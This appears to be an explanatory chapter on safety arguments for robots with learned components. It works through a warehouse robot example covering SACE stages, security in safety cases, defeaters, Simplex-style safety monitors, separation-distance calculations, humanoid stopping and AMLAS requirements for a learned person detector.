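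Past accidents are a limited guide to the safety of robots with learned components. Industrial robots have traditionally repeated programmed movements, often behind fences, so their accident records contain little evidence about robots that choose their own movements around people. McDermid and colleagues argue that autonomy can contribute to existing hazards and create new ones, and that a safety case has to cover both. For example, falling boxes are an existing hazard, and a learned policy that grips boxes badly will drop more of them.

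Autonomy can also make an ordinary fault harder to handle. McDermid and colleagues note that if a mobile robot loses its drive or communications, there may be nobody present to deal with the fault.

The cause listed in an accident report may also be only part of the explanation. An investigator might reasonably list a bypassed protective device as the cause, even though workers bypassed it because the detector that triggers it kept raising false alarms.

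## What must a safety argument for the whole robot show?

A safety argument for the whole robot must show that the risk to people in this warehouse is acceptable, whether the danger comes from a broken part, an attacker or a policy error. Certificates support only parts of that claim, so someone still has to work out how else the robot could harm people and how the design prevents it.

SACE, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, divides this work into eight stages. Each stage produces documents and ends by fitting them into a ready-made pattern of claims. SACE supplements a conventional safety process, so the scanner's performance level still comes from ISO 13849-1. It covers a single robot, not a fleet of robots that work together, and only up to the point when the robot enters service.

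### Operating domain and hazardous scenarios

Stage 1 describes what the robot does by itself, its operating domain, and the scenarios it will meet there. The operating domain is the stated range of places, people, objects, and conditions that the safety case covers. For the warehouse robot, it might include dry aisles, adult workers, and forklifts, but exclude the loading dock and visiting children. In one scenario, the robot and a worker approach the same corner from different aisles.

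It is hard to choose how much detail the description of the operating domain should include. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls" without stating their material. Some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, and plastic strip curtains could cause the same problem in a warehouse. "People" is also too coarse a category if the detector finds standing workers more reliably than crouching ones. But every distinction multiplies the number of combinations, and four postures, three lighting levels, three floor conditions and five kinds of load already make 180.

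Stage 2 produces a list of hazardous scenarios. For each decision, engineers compare what is really there, what the robot believes is there and what it does. The table applies this to the moment before the arm swings towards a shelf:

| Is a worker within reach? | Does the robot believe so? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Swing at full speed | Possible serious injury |
| Yes | No | Swing at full speed | Possible serious injury |
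| Yes | Yes | Wait | Safe |
| No | Yes | Wait | No collision, but the robot blocks the aisle |
| No | No | Swing at full speed | Safe |

The policy causes the injury in the first row, and the detector causes it in the second. Hawkins and colleagues treat the robot's belief as a possible cause, not as part of the hazardous scenario. Both rows therefore give the same hazardous scenario: the robot is picking a box, a worker is within reach, and the robot swings its arm at full speed.

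### Safe operating concept and requirements

Stage 3 produces the safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot must behave to keep these scenarios from injuring anyone. Its requirements describe observable behaviour without mentioning particular components. A requirement might read: "When a person comes within 50 centimetres of the moving arm, the robot shall stop the arm before it touches them."

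The concept can also include restrictions that apply after a fault. If a camera fails, the robot might continue to drive with its arm folded, or work only in aisles that are closed to people.

Stage 4 divides each requirement among the parts of the robot. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the detector has 0.2 seconds to report a person, and the policy has 0.1 seconds to respond. The arm travels 30 centimetres in those 0.3 seconds and another 15 while braking, which leaves 5 centimetres to spare if the person stands still.

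If the chosen camera turns out to add a delay of 0.1 seconds, the arm needs 55 centimetres and no longer meets the requirement. Slowing the arm to 0.8 metres per second would reduce the distance to about 42 centimetres. The engineers would have to revise the requirements for the individual parts and show that the revised requirements together still satisfy the original one.

They also have to preserve its intent. A detector could satisfy "report every person within 0.2 seconds" even if it found a worker's body but missed her outstretched hand, which the robot's arm could then hit.

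### Design and hazardous failures

Stage 5 produces the design and a justification for each important decision in it. Duplicating a component is a common way to tolerate faults, but two copies of the same person detector would probably miss the same crouching worker. Hawkins and colleagues therefore call for diversity, such as a second sensor that works differently. They also recommend considering a runtime monitor, a component that checks the robot while it works and intervenes when it reaches a stated limit. The laser scanner and safety controller already do this for the base.

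Stage 6 produces a list of ways in which the chosen design could fail dangerously, with a remedy for each. One technique, called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), uses guide words to prompt engineers to think of failures:

| Guide word | Possible failure of the person detector |
|---|---|
| Less | It reports one worker where two are standing |
| Part of | It finds a worker's body but not her hand |
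| Other than | It classifies a sleeve as packaging |
| Intermittent | It finds a worker in only one image out of three |
| Erroneous but credible | It reports where a worker stood two seconds ago |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest the last two as additions for autonomous systems. The remedy can be a design change, a new requirement or a restriction on use. After a design change, the engineers have to repeat the analysis, because the change may introduce a new failure. For example, a rule that ignores isolated detections would prevent some false alarms but make intermittent detection more dangerous.

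### Behaviour outside the domain, and verification

A robot can leave its operating domain without moving, such as when a forklift leaks oil onto a floor that the safety case assumes is dry. Stage 7 produces a way to recognise the domain's boundary and a strategy for reducing risk outside the domain. The warehouse robot has no oil sensor, so its engineers might use wheel slip as a substitute and set the threshold low enough to leave a margin. They would also have to prevent the robot from switching rapidly between normal and restricted operation when slip is near the threshold.

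Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues mention that a driver can need around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking over. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot would travel more than 50 metres in that time.

Stage 8 produces the verification plan, a log of the work and the results. The plan can combine tests on the real robot, simulation and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property. A proof could show that the safety controller's program always cuts the power when the field is interrupted, but only if the model matches the real controller. For the arm, the plan would include tests with crouching dummies, different loads and different lighting, and justify why those tests cover the operating domain well enough.

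Engineers can complete all eight stages and still miss a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. A warehouse closed to the public is easier, but engineers can still only analyse situations they have thought of.

### How safe is safe enough?

The top claim in SACE uses the phrase "sufficiently safe", which others have to define. McDermid and colleagues describe a separate process for judging whether an autonomous system is socially acceptable, taking into account benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness. The result influences how safe the robot has to be. The process matters partly because the engineers who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it.

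The top claim for the warehouse robot could take one of three forms:

- **An absolute limit:** the robot causes at most one serious injury in ten million hours of operation.
- **A comparison with current practice:** the robot injures no more people than the workers and forklifts it replaces.
- **Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable:** any further reduction would cost far too much for the safety it would add.

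An absolute limit gives the reviewer a fixed test, but someone has to justify the number. With the invented limit above, a thousand robots running day and night could cause almost one serious injury a year. It is also hard to collect enough evidence about such rare events before the robots enter service.

A comparison seems more natural, but people disagree about the right baseline. Hawkins and colleagues report that the Law Commission, a UK law reform body, asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. The baseline may also be poorly understood. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that were never formally certified.

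An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. The warehouse robot might halve total injuries but double those among cleaners, who crouch more often. Hawkins and colleagues mention judging performance in specific scenarios as a way to avoid this.

The third form becomes stricter as technology improves, because a measure that is too expensive today may be cheap in five years. But a developer could do everything practicable and still build a robot that is too dangerous to use.

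In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) require the developer of a learned model to show first that conventional software could not reasonably do the job and that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's mistakes. The developer must then show that the probability of dangerous failures both is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a numerical target.

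An automated transport vehicle might be designed to drive on when a worker waves it through. The dangerous failure is detecting a wave that the worker did not give. A comparison with human forklift drivers might lead to a target of at most one such mistake in 10,000 encounters. If the best practicable model makes one in 2,000, the vehicle must not rely on it. If the model makes one in 20,000 but inexpensive extra training data would halve that rate, the model meets the target but the developer hasn't done enough.

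The two criteria also need different evidence. Better training data can lower the failure rate, but only separate tests can show whether the rate meets the target. Requiring both is the most convincing option because developers then cannot excuse a poor result by pointing to their effort, or skip a cheap improvement because the result is already good.

### Security in the argument

None of SACE's eight stages is devoted to security. Yet most of their evidence describes the robot as it was when the engineers examined it, and an intruder could change the robot afterwards. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security.

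Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, worked out how security changes a safety case. They took an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, and went through it claim by claim. The hazards stayed the same, but the probability of an accident could change because an attacker may deliberately create the worst conditions. They found that several parts of the argument needed additional evidence:

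- **Supply:** the delivered device must match the one that the assessor evaluated, even if someone tries to tamper with it on the way.
- **Development tools:** a compromised tool could insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report an error.
- **The future:** attackers improve, so a device may need replacing before its parts wear out.
- **Confidentiality:** leaked design details could help someone plan an attack.

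Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the safety case has to address security explicitly. They also proposed an eight-step risk assessment that starts from an existing safety case, identifies possible attackers and concentrates on attacks with large consequences. Their example was only an outline, so it shows where security affects the argument but not how much safer the extra work makes a device.

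For the warehouse robot, the top two levels of the argument could read as follows:

- **Top claim:** The robot is acceptably safe for people in this warehouse.
- **Claim 1:** The operating domain and the list of hazardous scenarios match the warehouse.
- **Claim 2:** The base stops before it reaches a person.
- **Claim 3:** The arm does not injure anyone within its reach.
- **Claim 4:** The robot remains acceptably safe when it leaves its operating domain.
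- **Claim 5:** People set up, use and maintain the robot as the other claims assume.
- **Condition on the evidence for all five claims:** The robot is free from corruption.

In European machinery law, corruption is an accidental or intentional alteration of hardware, software or data that could make a machine dangerous. Freedom from corruption is a condition here because it lets the reviewer apply evidence about the robot in the test hall to the robot in the aisle, but does not prevent any injury by itself.

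| Claim | What corruption would do | What remains to be shown without corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain and hazards | The description of the warehouse stands, but an altered robot may create new hazards | That the list includes situations such as a worker crouching behind a pallet |
| 2. Base | The claim falls if someone shrinks the scanner's field or changes the controller's program | That the field is long enough for a full load and the actual floor |
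| 3. Arm | The claim falls if someone alters the detector, the policy or the messages between them | That the detector finds people and the policy keeps the arm away from them |
| 4. Outside the domain | The claim falls if someone changes the limits or the sensor readings | That the robot notices an oily floor and responds safely |
| 5. People | Training records stand, but correct use of an altered robot may still be dangerous | That workers follow the instructions when they are in a hurry |

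Corruption may invalidate only some of the claims. False messages in ROS 2 could defeat the claim about the arm while the scanner still stopped the base. University of York guidance gives a similar example: false data sent to a vehicle's planner could make the vehicle crash into obstacles its lidar had already detected. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to trace which files, settings and messages each piece of evidence depends on.

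Evidence for the condition could include signed software, a check of the scanner's settings at every start, SROS2 in strict mode and the security certificates for the relevant parts. It should also include checks for accidental changes, because a failed update can damage a file without any attacker. Even perfect evidence of this kind would not address anything in the last column, which is most of the work for the arm.

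The argument also has to cover conflicts between safety and security measures. The UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) warns that unmanaged conflicts can introduce new failures. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) says there is still little guidance on arguing for safety and security together, and proposes a framework for doing so.

### Defeaters and confidence

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) made defeaters central to the argument templates that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and changes to the system over time.

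There are two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test in which the base hit a dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For instance, the stopping tests in the earlier example were run on a dry floor, so they leave doubt about how the base stops on a wet one.

Suppose the reviewer records the wet floor as a defeater of claim 2. The engineers repeat the test and find that the base needs an extra 30 centimetres to stop. They can enlarge the scanner's field, slow the robot down or exclude wet floors from the operating domain. Excluding wet floors moves the problem to claim 4, because the robot must now recognise a wet floor. Whichever they choose, the engineers should record the doubt and their answer in the argument so that the next reviewer can check both.

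To find defeaters, the Adelard paper suggests looking for missing hazards, insufficient testing and personal bias, and writing a counter-case, which is an argument meant to refute the claim. A counter-case for the arm might start with the 5 centimetres of spare distance in the earlier calculation. A worker who leans towards the arm at half a metre per second would cover that distance in a tenth of a second.

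The remaining doubt is hard to express as a number, because a reviewer can only guess the chance that each claim is false and rarely knows how the doubts are connected. Suppose the reviewer gives each of the five claims a 5% chance of being false. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is about 23%. If a single mistake, such as a wrong description of the warehouse, would make all five false together, the chance could be as low as 5%.

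Bloomfield and colleagues regard confidence calculations as a research topic. They expect many assessors to judge confidence qualitatively, by addressing defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) until none seems significant. Adler and Klaes cite research that found no plausible justification for using confidence calculations to decide which critical systems to deploy.

Measurements from robots in service offer a better check. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, includes such measurements, called safety performance indicators. Adler and Klaes explain that a developer attaches them to claims and assumptions to check after deployment whether those claims and assumptions are true.

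The earlier calculation of the switch's life assumed 96,000 openings a year, or about 263 a day. If the robot records 500 a day, the assumption is wrong, even though nobody has been hurt. A second indicator could count how often the scanner finds a person the detector missed. Each case would reveal a gap in the detector's abilities, possibly one nobody had thought to test. This indicator would not cover people whom only the arm can reach.

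### One-sided arguments and paperwork

Critics object that people who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

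A well-drawn diagram could hide the same problem for the warehouse robot. It might show hundreds of successful picking tests as evidence for claim 3, although none involved a person near the arm.

Adler and Klaes discussed further problems with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. There are no objective criteria for accepting a safety case, so two auditors may disagree about the same one. Few people understand both safety engineering and machine learning well enough to review it. Suppliers may also refuse to reveal details that reviewers need. A checklist requires less reasoning than a safety case and can be faster and cheaper.

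A checklist also contains an argument, but an unstated one. As Adler and Klaes point out, an auditor can check every document that a standard requires without seeing why those documents together make the machine safe. If the argument relies on safety functions being simple, the auditor may not notice that a robot with a learned policy breaks that assumption. An auditor can at least challenge an argument that is written down.

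Independent review is the usual remedy for a biased author. For design reviews, Hawkins and colleagues suggest using a more independent reviewer when the risk is higher, and someone from another organisation for high-risk systems. A reviewer the manufacturer chooses and pays may still hesitate to reject the safety case, so it helps if the reviewer has to publish, or at least record, any objections.

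Explicit defeaters make a one-sided argument easier to detect, because a reviewer can see which doubts the author considered. But an author can still choose only doubts that are easy to answer, so it is better if someone else writes the counter-case, with access to the robot and the test data.

Field data depend less on opinion, but they are available only after people start working beside the robot. The most useful indicators therefore count events that come before an injury, such as cases where the detector missed a person but the scanner caught them.

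## Can a conventional safety system make a learned controller safe?

A conventional safety system can prevent many of the injuries a learned controller might cause, as long as it detects the danger in time and slowing or stopping the robot is enough to remove that danger. In the most common design, the learned controller does the task while a simple certified system limits the robot's speed, force or distance from people. On the warehouse robot, the policy drives the base, and the scanner and safety controller stop it when someone comes too close. The engineers then only have to show that the stop works however badly the policy drives.

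### The Simplex architecture

The general form of this design is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that it began as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the task but comes with no guarantee of safety.
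- The safe controller is simple and usually just brings the machine to a halt.
- The monitor watches the machine and switches to the safe controller when necessary.

The safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The warehouse robot's safety controller can only cut the power, not find a box or steer around a shelf, so an assessor can examine it thoroughly.

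The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues tested this on a pole balanced upright on a rotating arm. They estimated the range of positions and speeds from which the safe controller could still bring the pole upright. For a small rover, they used a simpler set of limits, which can include speed and distance from obstacles.

If engineers can certify only a small range, the monitor has to interrupt the learned controller often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot several safe controllers to choose from and recalculated the range for the current conditions as it drove. In their tests, the robot stayed safe both when they introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate demonstrations was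 driving.

A safety argument based on Simplex needs four conditions:

- The safety system does not share faults with the learned controller.
- It detects the hazard in every form the safety case covers.
- It has enough time to act.
- The robot can reach a safe state.

The first condition rules out a second copy of a learned component. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also warns that such a copy could share the original's faults. The warehouse robot's scanner uses a laser and written rules, so a shortage of crouching people in the training images does not affect it.

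### Working out the separation distance

The third condition depends mostly on distance. In speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as the person crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective field.

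The protective field has to allow for a person who keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. For a robot that brakes evenly, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives this formula for the minimum distance S:

S = v_h × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C

Here v_h is the person's speed, v is the robot's speed, T is the reaction time of the safety system, a is the robot's deceleration and C is an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes to a stop in 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second:

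- The person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres before the robot has stopped.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 metres before it starts to brake.
- The robot covers another 0.25 metres while braking.

The total is 1.57 metres before allowances. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists three: how far a body part can reach into the field before the sensor detects it, the error in measuring the person's position, and the error in measuring the robot's position. The two-metre protective field in the earlier example would leave 43 centimetres for all three.

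*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second as the default when the system doesn't measure the person's actual speed. For someone running at 3 metres per second, the required distance would be 2.55 metres.

The formula and the default speed come from research based on ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the distance formulas into Annex L and made them part of the requirements. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, also uses 1.6 metres per second for walking, and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. ISO revised ISO 13855 in 2024, so an integrator should take the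 allowances from the current texts.

Delay increases the required distance because the person and the robot both keep moving. If a slower sensor added 0.3 seconds, they would move another 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 metres closer together, and the required distance would rise to 2.35 metres. The two-metre field would then be too short even without allowances.

The same formula also gives the highest safe speed at each distance. The table leaves out the allowances, so the real limits would be lower:

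| Distance to the person | Highest speed with a 0.2-second reaction | Highest speed with a 0.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.17 m/s | The robot must stand still |
| 1.00 m | 0.59 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 1.57 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| 2.35 m | 1.48 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

A robot that stops quickly can work much closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives the example of an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second but reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. It needs about 24 centimetres of separation, before adding allowances for the person's position and for intrusion. Some methods calculate everywhere the person and the robot could be before the robot stops, which lets the robot keep working about 20 centimetres from a person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that these methods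 need continuous measurements of the person's pose, which a scanner near the floor cannot provide.

The scanner could still do more to protect people from the warehouse robot's arm if the safety controller stopped the arm whenever anyone entered a larger field. If the arm reached 0.8 metres beyond the base and had the same speed and stopping time, the field would have to extend 2.37 metres from the base, plus allowances. The arm would then stop almost every time someone walked down the aisle. The field would also have to exclude the shelves, which would otherwise trigger it, so it would miss a worker reaching through from the next aisle.

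### Where security returns

The stop doesn't depend on what the policy commands, so it works just as well when an intruder has taken over the policy. This holds only if the intruder can't use the ROS 2 computer to change the limits, the firmware or the path of the stop signal.

The limits include the choice of protective field. Many mobile robots use a smaller field when they drive slowly, to get through narrow spaces. At 0.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot needs a field of only 0.53 metres before allowances. If the safety controller took the speed from a ROS 2 message, an intruder could drive the robot at 1.0 metres per second while reporting 0.2. The controller would then select the smaller field, and the robot would hit the person before it stopped. The controller therefore needs its own speed sensors on the wheels.

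If the motor controllers do the braking, altered firmware in them could have a similar effect. At half the normal deceleration, the robot would need 2.62 metres to stop instead of 1.57. The stop signal should run directly from the safety controller to the power switches, because a compromised computer in between could discard it.

Separate hardware is the easiest of these arrangements to defend in a safety case, but it adds weight and uses power. Nesti and colleagues instead put the learned controller and the safety system on one chip. The learned controller runs under Linux, which they treat as untrustworthy, while the monitor and the safe controller run in a separate virtual machine that handles the sensors and motors. A hypervisor, a small program underneath both, keeps them apart and limits communication delays between them. The safety case needs evidence that the hypervisor works and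 that the integrator has configured it correctly.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The fourth condition is hard to meet for two-legged robots. Because they can fall when they lose power, their safe state is a balanced stand, which depends on working motors, sensors and software. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap".

One project built a conventional safety stop around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain monitored the open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a certified safety controller sent a stop message by radio, and the G1's own software had to bring the robot to a balanced stand.

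In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, two switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Nobody has established such a rate for the G1's balancing software. Stopping too abruptly can topple the robot, so braking harder doesn't solve the problem. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still.

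The mechanical stop alone took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. Ding and colleagues put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds, apparently using the longest measured radio delay of 39 milliseconds. But the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which would raise the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person can walk two metres in that time, so the light curtain would have to be at least that far from the robot, and further if the robot might be walking towards the curtain.

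The researchers also interrupted the communication in four ways, three times each. The G1 reached a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds every time. The result is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare.

The design also has a security weakness, because the program that receives the stop message runs on the G1's ordinary Linux computer, alongside the balancing software. An intruder with full control of that computer could discard the message. The Bluetooth flaw described earlier made that level of control possible on several Unitree robots.

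Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to keep a humanoid out of positions from which it cannot stop safely. They recorded a G1 humanoid at work, recreated moments from the recordings in simulation and triggered a stop at each one. A stop counted as safe if the robot ended up standing stably on both feet without falling, hitting anything forbidden or exceeding its joint limits. They then trained a neural network to estimate the chance of a safe stop from the robot's current state. When the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the robot stops early, while it can still do so safely.

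Failed stops were rare, so the network learned little from most random simulations. Sun and colleagues concentrated on states near the boundary between safe and unsafe stops, which reduced the number of unsafe states that the network labelled safe. The monitor covers only a known task and environment. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, point out that its estimates are not the kind of evidence that certification requires.

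A humanoid could also sit or kneel before its power goes off. Sitting is stable without power, but sitting down takes time and still relies on the balancing software.

### Dangerous loads, physical support and frequent stops

A conventional safety system usually has no information about what the robot is carrying. A force of 50 newtons, the limit for Class I robots, may be tolerable from a padded gripper. On a blade edge one centimetre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, the same force produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, which is 50 times the pressure mentioned earlier as below the pain threshold.

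A larger separation distance helps if the system has information about the knife. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) used a depth camera to set different distances for different parts of the body, and simulated a sharp tool in the robot's hand in one test. But putting the knife in a sheath is usually better, because this kind of monitoring has to locate a person's wrists and head reliably, which is much harder than detecting that something has entered a field.

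When a robot carries hot liquid, a safety stop can cause an injury by spilling it. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the liquid's surface tilts by about 11 degrees. In a container 20 centimetres wide, the liquid rises about 2 centimetres at the front edge before any sloshing. Braking half as hard would halve the rise, but the robot would need 2.62 metres to stop, as calculated above. A lid would let the robot brake harder without spilling the liquid.

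Separation monitoring doesn't work for a robot that physically supports a person, because the robot has to touch the person to do its job. Suppose a care robot is helping a patient out of a chair when a sensor fails. If the robot cuts power to its motors, the patient may fall, and if it freezes, the patient may be stuck half standing with only the robot to hold on to. The safest response is probably to lower the patient slowly back into the chair. To do that, the safe controller needs working motors and has to know where the chair is, so it is no longer very simple.

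Frequent stops also give staff a reason to bypass the protection. At the 263 stops a day assumed earlier, a robot that lost ten seconds per stop would stand still for about 44 minutes a day. Larger fields and slower sensors would make this worse.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes recording where people actually stand and redesigning the fields accordingly. This could remove many unnecessary stops, but the fields must still protect a technician who visits only once a month. The safety system could also send the learned controller what it has detected. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this to avoid unnecessary switching. On the warehouse robot, the scanner could report a person in the warning field, and the policy could slow down or take another aisle. Information should flow only from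 the scanner to the policy, so that a faulty policy cannot influence the scanner.

### Hazards that distance sensors cannot detect

A distance sensor can't detect a box slipping out of the gripper or dirt on the camera lens. The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues therefore includes separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. For the warehouse robot, these might check that the aisle is bright enough for the camera, that the lens is clean and that the arm stays within its permitted area.

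Some of these hazards have simple physical signs. A force sensor in the wrist can detect that a load is shifting, and a written rule can then make the arm lower it. Other hazards are harder to define. Nesti and colleagues suggested monitoring the neural network itself for uncertain outputs or inputs unlike its training data, but left this for future work. Such a monitor could still miss the sleeve that the detector confidently misclassifies as packaging.

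A monitor can also calculate which positions the robot could reach in the next few moments and switch to a backup controller before the robot can reach an unsafe one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as a basis for switching decisions in Simplex. Someone still has to define the unsafe positions in advance, and the system has to be able to detect them. For example, a rule against lifting a heavy box over a person's head only works if a sensor can find the head.

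### What manufacturers have built

Agility Robotics, an American company, has changed the safety system of its two-legged robot, Digit, several times. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost its connection to the controller.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced an onboard safety controller for its Digit robot and a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power. The controller's safety functions meet Performance Level d (PL d), according to The Robot Report. That rating alone does not show that the balancing software will keep Digit upright during the stop.

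*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. Those hours provide little evidence about how safely the robots would work next to people, because Agility still kept every Digit it had deployed behind barriers.

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work near people without barriers. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The detection software runs on an NVIDIA computer, and NVIDIA (2026) describes Agility as the first company to use parts of its new safety platform for robots. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that another supplier, FORT Robotics, is adding a handheld stop device and systems that give the robot information from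 beyond its own sensors. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

Boston Dynamics also intends its humanoid, Atlas, to work without fences. In a 2026 webinar, the company said it expected Atlas to pause when a person comes within two metres. Within one metre, the robot would lower itself, put down its load or stand still, depending on what it was doing. A person walks two metres in 1.25 seconds, so if Atlas is standing in one place, it has that long to detect them and stop moving. If it is walking towards them at 1 metre per second, it has 0.77 seconds.

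The company also recommends that people stay two metres away from Spot, its four-legged robot. Instructions like this come last in the ISO 12100 order of remedies, whereas the planned boundary around Atlas is a testable protective function.

Digit 5 departs from the basic Simplex design because the safety system meant to catch the learned controller's mistakes also relies on AI. If that system's person detector misses a crouching worker, the safety controller will not stop the robot for her unless another sensor detects her.

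## What must be shown when a learned component performs a safety function?

When a learned component performs a safety function, the safety case must show that the component's dangerous mistakes are rare enough in every situation the case covers, not just on average. Suppose the warehouse robot's person detector, instead of its laser scanner, now triggers the protective stop. The safety controller and power switches stay the same, but their input now comes from a trained model. Under TR 5469, this is usage level A1, in which the AI makes decisions inside a safety-related system.

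Such a detector is useful because a camera can cover the space around the arm and distinguish a worker from a stack of boxes, while the scanner monitors a flat slice of space near the floor. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a detector that stops a fixed robot arm for people but lets it keep working when a driverless vehicle passes.

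AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the safety case for one learned component. It comes from the University of York, like SACE, which covers the whole robot. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, which the table applies to the person detector:

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | One way it fails |
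|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector's requirements cover its part in every hazardous scenario | Hazard analysis and descriptions of the robot and warehouse | The analysis considers the wheels but forgets the arm |
| 2. Safety requirements | A model that meets the numerical requirements is good enough for the robot | Expert review or simulation | The numbers leave out people who look small in the image |
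| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to train and test the model | Checks against written data requirements | Hardly anyone in the images is crouching |
| 4. Model learning | The developers chose and trained the model suitably | A development log and internal test results | The developers repeat the internal tests until a model happens to pass |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets its requirements on new data | Tests by an independent team | The test images come from the same videos as the training images |
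| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements on the robot | Tests on the robot's own computer, and monitoring | A compressed version of the model misses people the original found |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake, including all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. However, the system's developers worked only in simulation and say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

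### From stopping distance to model requirements

The robot must stop before its base or arm touches a person walking towards it. Suppose the camera takes ten images per second and the detector may need up to five of them to find someone, so detection can take up to 0.5 seconds. Processing and the safety controller add 0.2 seconds. With the speeds and braking used earlier, the separation formula gives 2.87 metres. The arm's reach adds 0.8 metres, and an assumed allowance of 0.33 metres brings the total to 4 metres.

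The requirement on the detector then becomes: "When a person comes within 4 metres, the detector shall report them in at least one of the next five images." AMLAS keeps requirements independent of the technology at the scoping stage, so this one doesn't mention machine learning.

The next stage has to express this in pixels, which are what the model receives. With one plausible camera, a worker 4 metres away would be 255 pixels high when standing at 1.7 metres, but only 135 pixels high when crouching at 0.9 metres. A requirement to find every figure at least 200 pixels high would not cover her when she crouched.

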